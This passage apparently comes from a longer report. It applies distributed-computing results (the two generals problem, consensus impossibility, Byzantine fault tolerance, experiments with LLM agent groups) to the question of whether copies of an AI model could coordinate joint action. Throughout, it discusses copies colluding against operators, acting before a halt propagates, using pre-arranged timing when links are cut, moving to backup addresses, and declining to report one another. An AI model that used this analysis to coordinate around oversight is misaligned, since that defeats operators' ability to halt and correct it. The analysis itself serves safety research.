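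Both calculations also assume a fixed job, but a larger group can take on a larger job. *Gustafson's law*, which Gunther also discusses, lets the parallel part of the work grow with the number of workers. If 5 percent of the time goes to sequential work, 1,200 copies get through about 1,140 times as much as one copy. Searching many separate programs for security flaws is close to this case, because each copy can take a different program and report only what it finds. Writing one large program together is much closer to Gunther's case, because a change by one copy can affect what many others are doing.

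## Can copies be certain they will all act at the same moment?

The calculations so far assume that every message arrives. Operators can cut links, and real links lose some messages, so a copy that sends a warning can't assume that anybody has read it. Usually it can send the warning again. But if the copies must all act at the same moment or not at all, the possibility of losing a message means they can't be certain that they will all act together.

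### The two generals

Halpern and Moses set out the standard version of the problem in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*. Two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops above a valley where the enemy is waiting. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who takes an hour to cross and may get lost or be captured. On this night, every crossing goes smoothly. How long do the generals need to arrange an attack?

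Two generals whose messages may be lost can never be certain they will attack together. General A sends the message "attack at dawn" and it arrives, but A doesn't know that, so General B sends back a confirmation. B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and A won't attack without it, so A has to confirm receiving it. However many messages they exchange, the sender of the latest one doesn't know whether it arrived.

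A cleverer scheme can't get round this. The proof covers every possible rule the generals might follow, and it works by taking away one message at a time:

1. Suppose some rule guarantees that neither general ever attacks alone, and that on some night both attack after the messenger has made five deliveries.
2. Say the fifth delivery went from A to B. Imagine a second night that is identical except that this message, and any sent later, goes missing. A has seen exactly the same things on both nights, so A attacks on both.
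3. The rule never leaves a general to attack alone, so B must attack on the second night too. Both generals now attack after only four deliveries.
4. The same reasoning removes the fourth message, whoever sent it, and then the third, the second and the first.
5. The generals therefore attack on a night when no message arrives at all. But they had no plan to attack without messages, so no such rule exists.

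Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, call this the first problem in distributed computing proved unsolvable. They trace it to a 1975 paper by Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber on the design of network communications, and credit the database researcher Jim Gray with formalising it in 1978. Yemini and Cohen gave a detailed proof in 1979.

Halpern and Moses prove that even if the generals don't have to attack at the same moment, no rule can guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will, except a rule under which neither ever attacks. All these results assume that the generals are loyal and never fall ill, so the difficulty comes entirely from the messenger. Members who crash or lie pose a separate problem that these results don't cover.

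### Why confirmations never add up to common knowledge

Each delivery adds one level of knowledge. When the order arrives, B knows about it. When the confirmation arrives, A knows that B knows, and after the next delivery, B knows that A knows that B knows. Common knowledge requires infinitely many of these levels, so no finite number of messages can produce it.

The higher levels can change what people can work out. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a puzzle about muddy children. Two children both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew. He then asks whether either can prove that they are muddy themselves. Both answer no. When he asks again, both answer yes, because each has realised that the other would have answered yes the first time if they had seen a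 clean forehead. Without the announcement, they could have gone on answering no forever. Telling each child privately would not have helped, because neither would have known what the other had heard.

In the muddy children puzzle, the children need as many levels of knowledge (everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on) as there are muddy children, so a hundred muddy children need a hundred levels. A guaranteed simultaneous attack requires common knowledge, which includes every level without limit. Over a link that can fail at any time, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so without any messages arriving. For example, if everyone can see the same clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock.

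The puzzle's distinction also applies to instructions given to copies of a model. If an operator gives ten copies the same prompt without telling any of them that the others have it, they all know the instruction, but it isn't common knowledge. Adding the line "all ten of you have received this text" could make it common knowledge, provided the copies can rely on that line.

### Reliable messages with uncertain delays

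Uncertain delivery times can also prevent common knowledge, even when every message arrives. Halpern and Moses show this with two processors named R2 and D2. Suppose the 10,000 km cable joins them, and a message takes either 50 or 51 milliseconds (ms) to cross. R2 sends D2 a message that doesn't include the time it was sent.

After 51 ms, R2 can be sure that D2 has the message. But D2 doesn't know when R2 sent it, so D2 has to allow for the possibility that the message took only 50 ms and that R2 is still waiting to be sure. R2 therefore needs until 52 ms to know that D2 knows that R2 knows that D2 has the message. Each further level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another millisecond, and there are infinitely many levels, so R2 and D2 never reach them all.

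The problem is uncertainty about the delay, not its length. If every message took exactly 50 ms, and both sides knew it, the message would become common knowledge 50 ms after it was sent. A shared clock also solves the problem if R2 writes the sending time in the message, because both sides then know that it must have arrived within 51 ms of that time.

No real system has exact message delays or perfectly synchronised clocks, so strictly speaking, no real group ever gains new common knowledge. Halpern and Moses accept that this applies even to people in the same room. They explain that people and computers can still coordinate because only exactly simultaneous action requires common knowledge. Much everyday coordination allows some slack in timing, so weaker kinds of knowledge are enough.

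### When doubt about the last message matters

The generals refuse to take any risk. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) models players who weigh the risk against the reward. Surprisingly, two players who each look after their own payoff still won't take the risk.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* describes a game with two players, Lizzi and Joanna. With a probability of 51%, conditions are ordinary and both do best by waiting. Otherwise there is an opportunity, and both gain if they act together. A player who acts alone loses more than joint action would have earned her, while a player who waits risks nothing. Only Lizzi can see which situation they are in. If there is an opportunity, her computer automatically emails Joanna's, and the two computers keep confirming each other's messages until one is lost. Each player then sees how many messages her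 own computer sent.

Suppose the link loses 10% of messages. The reasoning goes like this:

- If conditions are ordinary, Lizzi knows it and waits.
- If Joanna receives nothing, there is a 91% chance that conditions are ordinary, so she waits too.
- If Lizzi's computer sent one message and got no reply, either the message was lost (a 10% chance) or the reply was (9%). It is therefore 53% likely that Joanna received nothing and is waiting. Acting alone costs more than success would gain, so Lizzi waits.
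- If Joanna's computer sent one reply and heard nothing further, the odds are again 53% that the reply was lost and Lizzi is waiting. Joanna waits.

The same argument applies to any number of messages, so both players wait even after a hundred confirmations. A more reliable link doesn't help, because however rare losses are, the last message is always slightly more likely to have gone missing than its reply. *Faulty Communication* finds that the result also holds with more realistic message timing and in groups of more than two.

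The conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs, however. At a 10% loss rate, Lizzi has no reason to wait if the harm from acting alone is less than 0.9 times the gain from success, provided she expects Joanna to act on receiving the first email. Copies working towards one shared goal would face a different calculation from Lizzi and Joanna. *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* (Halpern, 2018) describes the two generals as a team with identical payoffs, playing against nature. On such a team, waiting is no longer safe, because if Joanna acts while Lizzi waits, the failure hurts them both equally.

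With shared payoffs, the pair can follow the rule "act if there is an opportunity and you know of it". When there is an opportunity, they succeed 90% of the time and fail the other 10%. Following this rule is better than always waiting unless a failure loses more than nine times what a success gains. Neither player has a reason to abandon the rule after seeing how many messages her computer sent. The electronic mail game is therefore a much weaker obstacle for copies that share a goal than for players who each protect themselves.

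### How small can the risk be?

*A Tradeoff Between Safety and Liveness for Randomized Coordinated Attack Protocols* (Varghese and Lynch, 1992) allows the generals a small chance of disagreement. The generals exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, R, and an adversary chooses which messages to destroy but can't read them. The *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) call an adversary who can't see the generals' coin flips "oblivious".

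One general secretly picks a random whole number from 1 to R, called the key, and includes it in every message. Each general keeps a score, which starts at 0. When a general receives a message, they raise their score to one more than the highest score the other has reported. After the last round, a general attacks if they want to, they know the other wants to as well, and their score is at least as high as the key.

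Suppose there are ten rounds, and the adversary lets every message through for four rounds, then one message in the fifth, then none. One general finishes with a score of 4 and the other with 5. If the key is between 1 and 4, both attack. If it is 6 or more, neither does. They disagree only if the key is 5, which has a one in ten chance. The scores never differ by more than one, so for R rounds the chance of disagreement is at most 1/R, whatever the adversary does.

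No method can do better than a risk of 1/R after R rounds. Varghese and Lynch proved that an adversary can always force a risk of at least 1/(R + 1), and Lehnherr and Rajsbaum raised this bound to 1/R. Getting the risk down to one in a million therefore takes a million rounds, or almost 14 hours at 50 ms a round over the long cable.

An operator who could read the key would have more power than this adversary and could stop the messages at exactly the point where one copy would act and the other would not. Encrypting the key would prevent that. But an operator who only wanted to prevent a joint action could much more simply cut the link before the first message, and then neither copy would act.

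Random message loss is far less damaging than an adversary. *Coordination Through Stochastic Channels* (Fraigniaud, Patt-Shamir and Rajsbaum) studies links that lose each message independently with probability q. If q is at most one half, the lowest chance of disagreement two parties can achieve after r rounds is q to the power r. With 10% loss and nine rounds, that is one in a billion, compared with one in nine against the adversary.

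To get there, one general sends the order nine times and then attacks even without a confirmation, and the other attacks if at least one copy of the order arrives. This differs from the original problem, in which a general who hears nothing stays put.

Larger groups can do even better by passing messages on. One member sends the news to everyone, and everyone who receives it forwards it to everyone else. Fraigniaud and colleagues show that if a group has n members and each message arrives with probability p, the chance that anyone still lacks the news after these two rounds is at most n(1 − p²)ⁿ. For ten copies, that is less than one in a million if 10% of messages are lost. For a hundred copies, it is at most about 3 in 100 billion even if half are lost.

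These figures assume that losses are independent, and often they aren't. Halpern points out that congestion causes many losses, and that its probability is extremely hard to estimate. A congested link could easily lose nine messages sent in quick succession, and a cut cable certainly would. Spacing the messages out or sending them by different routes helps against such faults, but not against an operator who closes every route.

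Near-certainty is enough for most purposes. If a copy misreads its instructions once in a thousand attempts, that mistake is a million times as likely to spoil a joint action as the loss of nine independent messages, each with a one-in-ten chance of being lost. Making the link perfect would therefore hardly improve the group's chances.

### Prior plans and shared clocks

The impossibility proof depends on the generals having no plan to attack if no message arrives. Halpern explains that this condition is meant to exclude a trivial solution. If, before leaving for their hilltops, the generals had agreed to attack at dawn, they would need no messenger.

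Copies can share a plan without communicating, because their prompts all say "post at noon" or because shared training may have given them a plan that nobody wrote down. If their clocks agree to within 10 ms and each copy schedules a program to post at the planned time, the posts will go out within about 10 ms of each other, even if an operator has cut every link between the copies.

A prior plan doesn't help copies respond together to news that only one of them has. Suppose two copies plan to act at noon, and at eleven one of them learns that the plan has become dangerous. If its warning is lost, the other copy will act as planned. To avoid leaving that copy to act alone, the first would have to go ahead despite the danger. The earlier argument, which removes messages one at a time, then applies with acting and waiting reversed. If the copies act when they hear nothing and their link may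 fail, no rule that always keeps them together can ever let them cancel.

In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) consider messages that arrive, but at uncertain times. They argue that the usual definition of common knowledge is too strict because it requires everyone to gain that knowledge at the same instant. By that standard, people in a video meeting never have common knowledge of anything said in it, since the sound reaches each of them after a slightly different delay.

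Their definition ties each person's knowledge to an event instead of a moment. Suppose a pigeon always delivers a note from one city to another in seven to eight hours. When the sender releases the pigeon, she knows that the receiver will know the note's contents when he reads it. When he reads it, he knows that she knew this at release, and so on without end. The note is therefore common knowledge between the sender at release and the receiver at arrival, even though the two events are hours apart. The definition matches the usual one when nobody's knowledge changes over time.

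Gonczarowski and Moses apply this to a version of the generals' problem. Around noon, one general learns whether conditions will be right for an attack at sundown, and each army needs an hour to prepare. A messenger is certain to arrive but takes between one and two hours. Under the old definition, the generals don't get common knowledge before sundown, so they would miss the attack if they waited for it. Under the new one, the first general can start preparing when the messenger leaves and the second when the messenger arrives. Both are ready by sundown, which is their signal to attack.

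The solution needs guaranteed delivery, so it doesn't help the original two generals or Lizzi and Joanna. It does work for copies that share a reliable message board. Suppose one copy posts at eleven, "Move to the backup address at noon." If every copy is certain to read the board before noon, they can all move together even though they read the post at different times. If some copies might skip the board, or the operator might delete the post, the copies again can't be certain that the others will move.

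### Which joint actions need the same moment?

Acting at exactly the same moment is the strictest of several possible requirements. The table summarises what copies with no prior plan can guarantee by exchanging messages. The "window" is the longest possible delivery time minus the shortest.

| The copies must act | Messages can get lost | Messages always arrive, but with no time limit | Messages always arrive within a known window |
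|---|---|---|---|
| At the same instant | No | No | Only with a shared clock or no uncertainty about delay |
| Within a fixed interval of each other | No | No | Yes, if the interval is at least as long as the window |
| All of them, sooner or later | No | Yes | Yes |
| In a set order | The order holds, but some may never act | Yes | Yes |

The last row covers cases in which one copy must finish before another begins. Livshits and Moses (2023), in *Probable Approximate Coordination*, note that if messages can take any length of time, guaranteeing the order requires a chain of messages that passes through each acting agent in turn. For ten copies, that means at least nine messages, sent one after another. They also show that a group can do significantly better when message delays follow a known exponential distribution.

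Many large computer systems work without exact simultaneity. When a database with copies in several cities records a payment, the sites usually enter it at slightly different times. Halpern and Moses call this gap a "window of vulnerability", during which two sites may show different histories. Designers accept the gap because the histories soon match again.

Most of the collusion that worries safety researchers doesn't require copies to act at the same moment. Sellers can match each other's prices a minute apart. Copies that pass each other test answers, divide up a search for security flaws or decline to report one another can each act when convenient. A scheme that needs two approvals before a deadline works even if they arrive an hour apart.

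Timing matters more when the first action would alert the operator and give away the others. Even then, the copies only need to act before the operator can respond. If a halt takes 35 seconds to reach every copy, as in OpenAI's system, actions spread over ten seconds would all come early enough. Copies with a plan and ordinary clocks could manage that without sending messages. The two generals' problem is a serious obstacle only if the copies must decide on the action after launch, over a link that someone may be deliberately cutting, and a partial attempt would be much worse for them than none.

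## Can copies reach a decision when some fail or defect?

Even when every message arrives, a group may fail to reach a decision because some members crash, refuse to take part or lie. Suppose ten copies find that the address they agreed to use is down, and they must choose between two backups, 0 and 1. Some prefer 0 and others prefer 1 because they have read different pages.

Computer scientists call this the *consensus* problem. Aspnes, in *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus*, lists three conditions for solving it:

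- *Agreement*: all members that decide choose the same value.
- *Termination*: every member that hasn't failed eventually decides.
- *Validity*: the chosen value is one that some member started with.

A decision is final. Without the termination condition, the copies could avoid disagreement by never deciding, and without validity they could always choose 0, even if all ten preferred 1.

### One crash is enough

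Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus if messages can take any length of time and even one member may crash without warning. In a deterministic protocol, a member's starting value and the messages it receives fully determine what it does next. The theorem assumes that the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, but that members have no synchronised clocks and can't tell a crashed member from a slow one.

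The proof shows that the network can always keep the group undecided, meaning that both outcomes are still possible:

1. Some starting position is undecided. If all ten copies prefer 0 they must choose 0, and if all prefer 1 they must choose 1. Change their preferences from 0 to 1 one copy at a time. If every starting position had a settled outcome, the outcome would flip at some point, say when copy six changes. But copy six might crash before sending anything. The other nine would then see exactly the same things in both positions and would have to make the same decision, so at least one of the two positions was undecided after all.
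2. An undecided group can stay undecided while the network delivers the message that has waited longest, perhaps after some others. Otherwise the outcome would depend on the order of two steps. If different copies take the two steps, the order makes no difference to where the group ends up. If one copy takes both, that copy might crash straight afterwards, and the rest would have to decide without knowing what it had done.
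3. The network can repeat this forever. Every message arrives, every copy keeps working, and the group never decides.

No copy crashes in this endless run. The copies never decide because one of them might crash, so they can't make their decision depend on hearing from everyone. If all ten were certain to respond, each could wait for all ten preferences and apply the same rule to them.

The timing of a crash matters too. Fischer and colleagues give a protocol that always reaches a decision if a strict majority of members are running at the start and none crash during the protocol. So if an operator shuts down four of the ten copies beforehand, the other six can still decide, even if they don't know which four are gone.

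### Ways round the theorem

The endless run happens only if the network keeps delivering messages in an order that prevents a decision. Fischer and colleagues pointed out that their theorem doesn't rule out solving such problems in practice, and suggested requiring only that the protocol terminate with probability 1.

Michael Ben-Or published a protocol of this kind in 1983. Aspnes describes how it works when fewer than half the members may crash. With five copies, of which up to two may crash, each round goes like this:

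1. Every copy sends its preference to all five, including itself, and waits for three votes.
2. A copy that has received three votes for the same backup sends everyone a message ratifying it. The others send a question mark.
3. Every copy waits for three of these second messages. If all three ratify a backup, the copy decides on it. If only one or two do, the copy adopts that backup as its preference for the next round. If none do, it tosses a coin.

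Two backups can't both get three of the five votes, so copies never ratify different backups in the same round. If one copy sees three ratifications, every other copy must see at least one, because each copy misses at most two of the five messages. All the copies then vote the same way in the next round.

A run that never reaches a decision is still possible, but it has probability zero. In the worst case, however, the waiting time grows exponentially with the number of copies. Five coins all land the same way once in 16 attempts on average, while 1,200 coins practically never do. A shared random number would greatly shorten the wait for a large group, because every copy that had to toss a coin would get the same result. This works only if whoever controls the message delays cannot predict the number.

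Sometimes the network itself supplies enough randomness. In *Byzantine Consensus in the Random Asynchronous Model*, Danezis, Komatovic and colleagues (2025) prove that deterministic protocols can reach consensus with probability 1 if messages arrive in random order. They also mention protocols that have run for long periods on commercial networks without coin tosses or getting stuck.

The more common solution is to use timeouts. In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988) studied networks where message delays have a limit, but the limit is unknown or holds only after some unknown time. Their protocols never let two working members decide differently, however unreliable the network is, but they guarantee a decision only once delays stay within the limit. A group needs at least 2f + 1 members to survive f crashes, so a group of five copies can lose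 two.

Practical systems follow the same approach. Paxos, a widely used protocol, keeps a group of 2f + 1 machines available through f failures, according to the University of Utah's *CS6963 Distributed Systems*. An operator who slows the network between copies using such a protocol can delay their decision but can't make them reach two different ones. The copies can finish deciding once the disruption stops.

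Copies may not need a protocol if they share the right kind of storage. Aspnes notes that if members can only read and write shared memory, consensus remains impossible with one undetected crash. It becomes possible, with any number of crashes, if the memory can check a value and change it in a single step. For example, a file server could let only the first copy to try create a file called "plan". That copy writes its choice as it creates the file, and the others read it. This fails if the server goes down or someone tampers with the file, as the server's operator easily could.

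### When members can lie

A crashed member only stops sending messages, while a *Byzantine* member may do anything, including telling different members different things. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes a commander sending an order to the other generals of a Byzantine army. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal generals must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one the commander sent.

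Three generals can't cope with one traitor. Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the second lieutenant reports having heard "retreat". There are two possible explanations:

- The second lieutenant is lying. The commander is loyal, so the first lieutenant must attack.
- The commander sent two different orders. Both lieutenants are loyal, so they must do the same thing.

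The first lieutenant can't tell these cases apart and so has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, a second lieutenant who hears "retreat" from the commander has to retreat. If the commander is the traitor and sends them different orders, the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

A fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell each other what they heard and follow the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each of the other two still hears the real order in a majority of reports. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they compare the same three reports and reach the same conclusion.

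In general, tolerating f Byzantine members takes at least 3f + 1 members, so a group of 1,200 can tolerate at most 399. If it could tolerate 400, three generals could each simulate 400 members and so cope with one traitor among them, which is impossible.

Castro and Liskov (1999) explain the rule in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* by counting replies. If up to 399 of 1,200 agents may lie, an agent can't safely wait for more than 801 replies, because the liars may stay silent. But the missing replies may instead be from slow honest agents, so up to 399 of the 801 may be lies. The other 402 would still outnumber them. With 400 possible liars, the agent could safely wait for only 800 replies, and honest replies and lies might be tied at 400 each.

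Allowing some slack in timing doesn't reduce the share of generals who must be loyal. Lamport and colleagues show that more than two-thirds must be loyal even if the loyal generals only have to attack within ten minutes of each other, and close to the ordered time when the commander is loyal.

The table shows how many of the 1,200 agents can fail without endangering a guaranteed decision. The last column assumes a deterministic protocol.

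| Kind of failure | Delays have a known limit | Delays settle down eventually | Delays have no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashing | Any number | 599 | None |
| Lying, with signed messages | Any number, with conditions | 399 | None |
| Lying, without signatures | 399 | 399 | None |

### The cost in rounds and messages

A protocol that must handle f failures needs f + 1 rounds of messages in the worst case. The distributed-computing blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains that this holds even if members can only crash. A traitor can withhold information until the last round and then reveal it to only some of the other members. Adding a round lets those members compare what they received, but a second traitor can do the same in the new last round.

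Tolerating 399 failures takes 400 rounds. That is 20 seconds if ordinary programs exchange the messages over the 10,000 km cable, at 50 milliseconds a round, and an hour if copies have to read and write every message in nine-second turns.

The worst case is rare, however, and *early stopping* protocols finish sooner when fewer members actually fail. *Early Stopping in Byzantine Agreement* (1990) gives a lower bound of 12 rounds when ten members fail. Its protocol reaches that bound only if the group prepares for fewer failures, roughly the square root of its size (about 35 for 1,200 agents). If all members must decide in the same round, they need the full 400 rounds in some runs even when nobody fails. Protocols that make random choices can reduce the expected number of rounds to a constant.

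Reaching agreement also requires a minimum number of messages. *Bounds on Information Exchange for Byzantine Agreement* (Dolev and Reischuk, 1982) proves that with f Byzantine members, the honest members must send at least (1 + f/2)² messages in some runs, which is about 40,200 when f is 399. Without signatures, the minimum is n(f + 1)/4 for a group of n, or 120,000 messages for the 1,200 agents.

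Decentralized Thoughts' *Byzantine Agreement Needs Quadratic Messages* (2019) sketches the proof. If the group sends too few messages, some member hears from at most f/2 others, who could all be faulty and send it nothing. That member then cannot know what the rest decided. The same argument works if faulty members only fail to pass on messages and never lie. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023) extends the quadratic bound to every nontrivial agreement problem.

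These numbers are small for AI agents. The agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project sent 2.7 million messages, over 20 times the larger figure. The choice of protocol matters far more than the lower bound. The original method for unsigned messages, by Lamport and colleagues, could require so many messages that the total has about 1,200 digits, while later protocols need only on the order of n². If all 1,200 agents send each other one message, that takes 1,438,800 messages, and each might contain a single bit.

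Most of that communication goes toward telling everyone the result. *Reaching Univalency with Subquadratic Communication* (Lewis-Pye, 2026) shows that a group can settle the outcome with communication proportional to n log n if a small fraction of the honest members may get it wrong. If that fraction is 5 percent, 1,200 agents can tolerate 339 Byzantine members, with fewer than 60 honest agents ending up with the wrong answer. A final exchange among all the agents would correct them but make the total communication quadratic again.

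Randomised protocols can avoid quadratic communication under certain conditions. Algorand, for instance, picks small committees at random, which works if an attacker can't both take over committee members and erase the messages they have already sent.

### What signatures change

A digital signature lets anyone check who wrote a message and whether somebody has altered it. With signatures, the three generals can cope with one traitor after all. The lieutenants show each other the orders they received, and two conflicting orders with the commander's signature prove that the commander lied. Both lieutenants then take the same default action, such as retreating. Lamport and colleagues extend this to any number of traitors, provided message delays have a known limit.

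In *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right*, Sridhar, Tas and colleagues show that a group can withstand 99 percent Byzantine members only if everyone relying on its decisions is always online and passes on what they receive. If they are online only some of the time, or receive messages without passing them on, the limit drops to 49 percent. The lower limit applies to a copy that starts late or reads a shared board once an hour, because it can't tell which of two signed histories the others saw first.

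When message delays become bounded only eventually, signatures don't increase the number of faulty members a group can tolerate. Dwork and colleagues prove that the group still needs 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones. A liar can sign contradictory statements for two halves of the group, and both halves may decide before the proof of the contradiction arrives.

Signing messages is also unusually difficult for copies of a model, because each signer needs a secret key that no other member has, and copies with the same weights and prompt start with no such secrets. If the prompt contained a key, every copy could sign as any other. Each copy could run a program to generate its own random key, but the others would then have to learn which public key belongs to which copy, over a channel that nobody has tampered with. An operator who can read a copy's context or files could also take its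 key and sign messages in its name.

### Copies that refuse or report

A copy counts as Byzantine if it refuses to join a scheme, works against it or has instructions that an operator has secretly changed. In a group of 1,200 copies, if the scheme's protocol tolerates 399 Byzantine members, the other 801 can still agree on a plan. They can carry it out if 801 participants are enough, but if the plan needs all 1,200, one refusal stops it.

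Secrecy is much easier to break than agreement. Castro and Liskov's protocol doesn't prevent a faulty member from leaking information, and they explain that preventing leaks isn't feasible in general because members need to see the information they work on. Secret-sharing schemes, which split data so that no small group can read it, can protect some of that information. But copies need to understand a plan to carry it out, and any copy that understands it can report it to a human.

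Suppose each of the 1,200 copies independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting the scheme. On average, 12 copies will report it, far too few to disrupt a vote. But the chance that none does is only about 6 in a million. Even if each copy has just a 0.1 percent chance of reporting, the scheme stays secret only 30 percent of the time. Operators who receive and believe such reports don't need to break the group's consensus protocol.

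### Do identical copies fail independently?

The 3f + 1 rule applies when at most f members fail, but it doesn't give the probability of that. Castro and Liskov assume that members fail independently. To make this realistic when the system may be under attack, they recommend giving each machine different code, a different operating system, different passwords and a different administrator. Otherwise an attacker who finds one weakness can use it everywhere. The blog post *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), which discusses their paper of the same name, points out that even separately written programs may not be enough, because developers tend to make similar mistakes in the same tricky places.

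Running copies of one model is nearly the opposite of following this advice. A prompt that misleads one copy will probably mislead many others, and an argument that persuades one to refuse may persuade them all. Suppose each copy has a 10 percent chance of refusing. If the copies decide independently, about 120 of the 1,200 refuse, and the chance that 400 or more refuse is negligible. If they all reason identically from identical contexts, there is a 10 percent chance that all 1,200 refuse.

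Real groups probably fall in between. Say the 1,200 copies work in four teams of 300, and each team's shared context leads either all or none of its members to refuse. The protocol still works if one team refuses but not if two do, just as if the group had only four members. If each team independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing, two or more refuse about 5 percent of the time.

Correlation can help a colluding group as well as harm it. If no argument in any copy's context leads it to refuse, there may be no defectors, and the calculation that gave 6 in a million no longer applies. How often copies would defect has to be measured, and it may depend on how much their tasks differ. For operators who use several copies to check one another, correlation is mostly harmful, because copies that all make the same mistake still satisfy the agreement condition.

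### Guarantees and actual groups

The impossibility theorems rule out a guarantee that the group will reach a decision, but it may still reach one almost every time. Castro and Liskov used their protocol to run a file system that tolerated Byzantine members and was only 3 percent slower than a standard system without that protection.

Groups can also fail to reach a decision when no impossibility theorem applies. Agents that discuss a question in prose may misread a message, forget a vote or stop too early. If they have access to a command line, they could instead run ordinary consensus software and give it only their preferences. The software would count the votes and handle timeouts, but it couldn't make a copy carry out the result.

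Many joint actions don't need consensus. Copies that all received the same plan at launch have nothing left to decide. Most collusion that doesn't depend on exact timing, such as matching prices or declining to report one another, doesn't need a vote either.

Even choosing a backup address doesn't need consensus if the copies can change their minds. Each copy could forward every proposal it receives and go to backup 0 if anyone has proposed it, or to backup 1 otherwise. As long as messages between working copies eventually arrive, those copies all end up at the same address, even if others crash. One liar could send them all to backup 0, but couldn't keep them apart permanently. The drawback is that no copy ever knows for certain that all the others have arrived.

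## How well do AI agents work together when they can talk?

The consensus theorems limit what a group can guarantee even with the best possible procedure. Groups of language models that simply talk to each other often fall well short of those limits, even when every message arrives and no member lies. Each new generation of models may reduce the failures that come from using messages badly, but better models will not fully solve those that occur because messages are too slow or take too long to read.

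### Agreeing on a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave groups of agents a simple decision. Each agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50, and the group has to settle on any one of these starting numbers. In each round, every agent sends all the others a number and a short justification, reads what they sent, and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.

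Honest agents could solve this in one round with the rule "take the lowest number anyone proposed", but these agents had no such rule and had to work towards agreement through discussion. With no liars present, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of sixteen 33.3%. In most failures the agents ran out of rounds, and they rarely settled on an invalid number.

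The two models, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, were small, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The choice of model affected agreement much more than group size did. The 14B model reached valid agreement in 67.4% of runs and the 8B model in 15.8%. A prompt warning that some agents might be malicious, although none were, lowered the 14B model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four liars to eight honest 14B agents. In theory, a group of nine can tolerate two Byzantine members, even if they send different messages to different agents. These liars had to send everyone the same message, but even one sharply reduced the success rate, again mainly by stalling the group.

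Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with an even smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, and then changed only what the agents read. Fifteen honest agents faced a varying number of liars, some of whom pushed the group's number up and others down. By the 3f + 1 rule, the honest agents can cope with up to seven liars. With six, the unaided agents failed in all 30 trials, whether a game lasted 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

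The remedy was a filter from classical distributed computing, a short program that sorts the numbers each agent receives and removes the few highest and few lowest before the model sees them. With the filter, the honest agents agreed almost every time. Even when there were no liars, it raised the success rate from six trials in ten to ten in ten. A simpler list was therefore enough for the agents to agree without extra messages.

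These liars were easy to filter out because they proposed extreme values. Anand and Pappas point out that a cleverer liar could choose values within the honest range and get past the filter. The filter also added little on a network where only some pairs of agents could talk, because the agents there already agreed in most cases where agreement was theoretically possible.

Sorting works for numbers, but agents usually exchange answers and arguments. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares an earlier method, which relies on each sender's stated confidence, with one in which each agent scores the answers it receives, discards a few of those it rates below its own, and then revises its answer. The test used 30 common-sense questions and seven agents: four running GPT-5, two running the weaker GPT-4o, and one liar that always claimed complete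 confidence. When every agent could talk to every other, average accuracy under the earlier method fell from 69% to 14% over the discussion. When the agents did their own scoring, it stayed at 69.5%, so the discussion no longer reduced accuracy but didn't improve it either.

### Is there a maximum group size?

An earlier experiment suggested that each model has a group size beyond which agreement becomes practically impossible. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave groups of up to 1,000 agents two options and no reason to prefer either. One agent at a time read a list of everyone's current choices and then chose again.

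Most models tended to follow the majority, and the strength of this tendency, β, determined whether the group converged. Let m be the share of agents choosing the first option minus the share choosing the second, so that a 60–40 split gives an m of 0.2. The probability that an agent picks the first option is roughly

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

If β is 1, an agent that sees a 60–40 split joins the majority about 60% of the time, so the split stays about the same. If β is 3, the agent joins the majority 77% of the time, and the majority keeps growing.

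For most models, β fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated the critical group size at about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. These models are now old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

Every agent already had a complete and current list of the others' choices, so a better channel would not remove the limit. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) re-analyses the result and concludes that a group of any size would agree on one option if β stayed above 1. The limit therefore comes from how the model detects a majority in a longer list. The difficulty may not be with counting, however, because De Marzo and colleagues found no major difference between models or list lengths on simple counting tasks.

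### Combining what each agent knows

Copies have more to gain from talking when each knows something the others don't. *Silo-Bench* (2026) tests this by dividing the information for a task among the agents. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded on 62% of the tasks at the easiest level and 12% at the hardest. No run with 50 or more agents succeeded at the hardest level, while the success rate at the easiest level stayed above 40% even with 100 agents.

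The researchers also gave all the information to a single agent to check that the tasks weren't too hard, and they attribute most of the gap to coordination. Some agents collected nearly all the information they needed but still gave a wrong final answer. Larger groups also communicated more sparsely, even though their tasks called for more exchange. Both problems suggest that the agents used their communication channel poorly.

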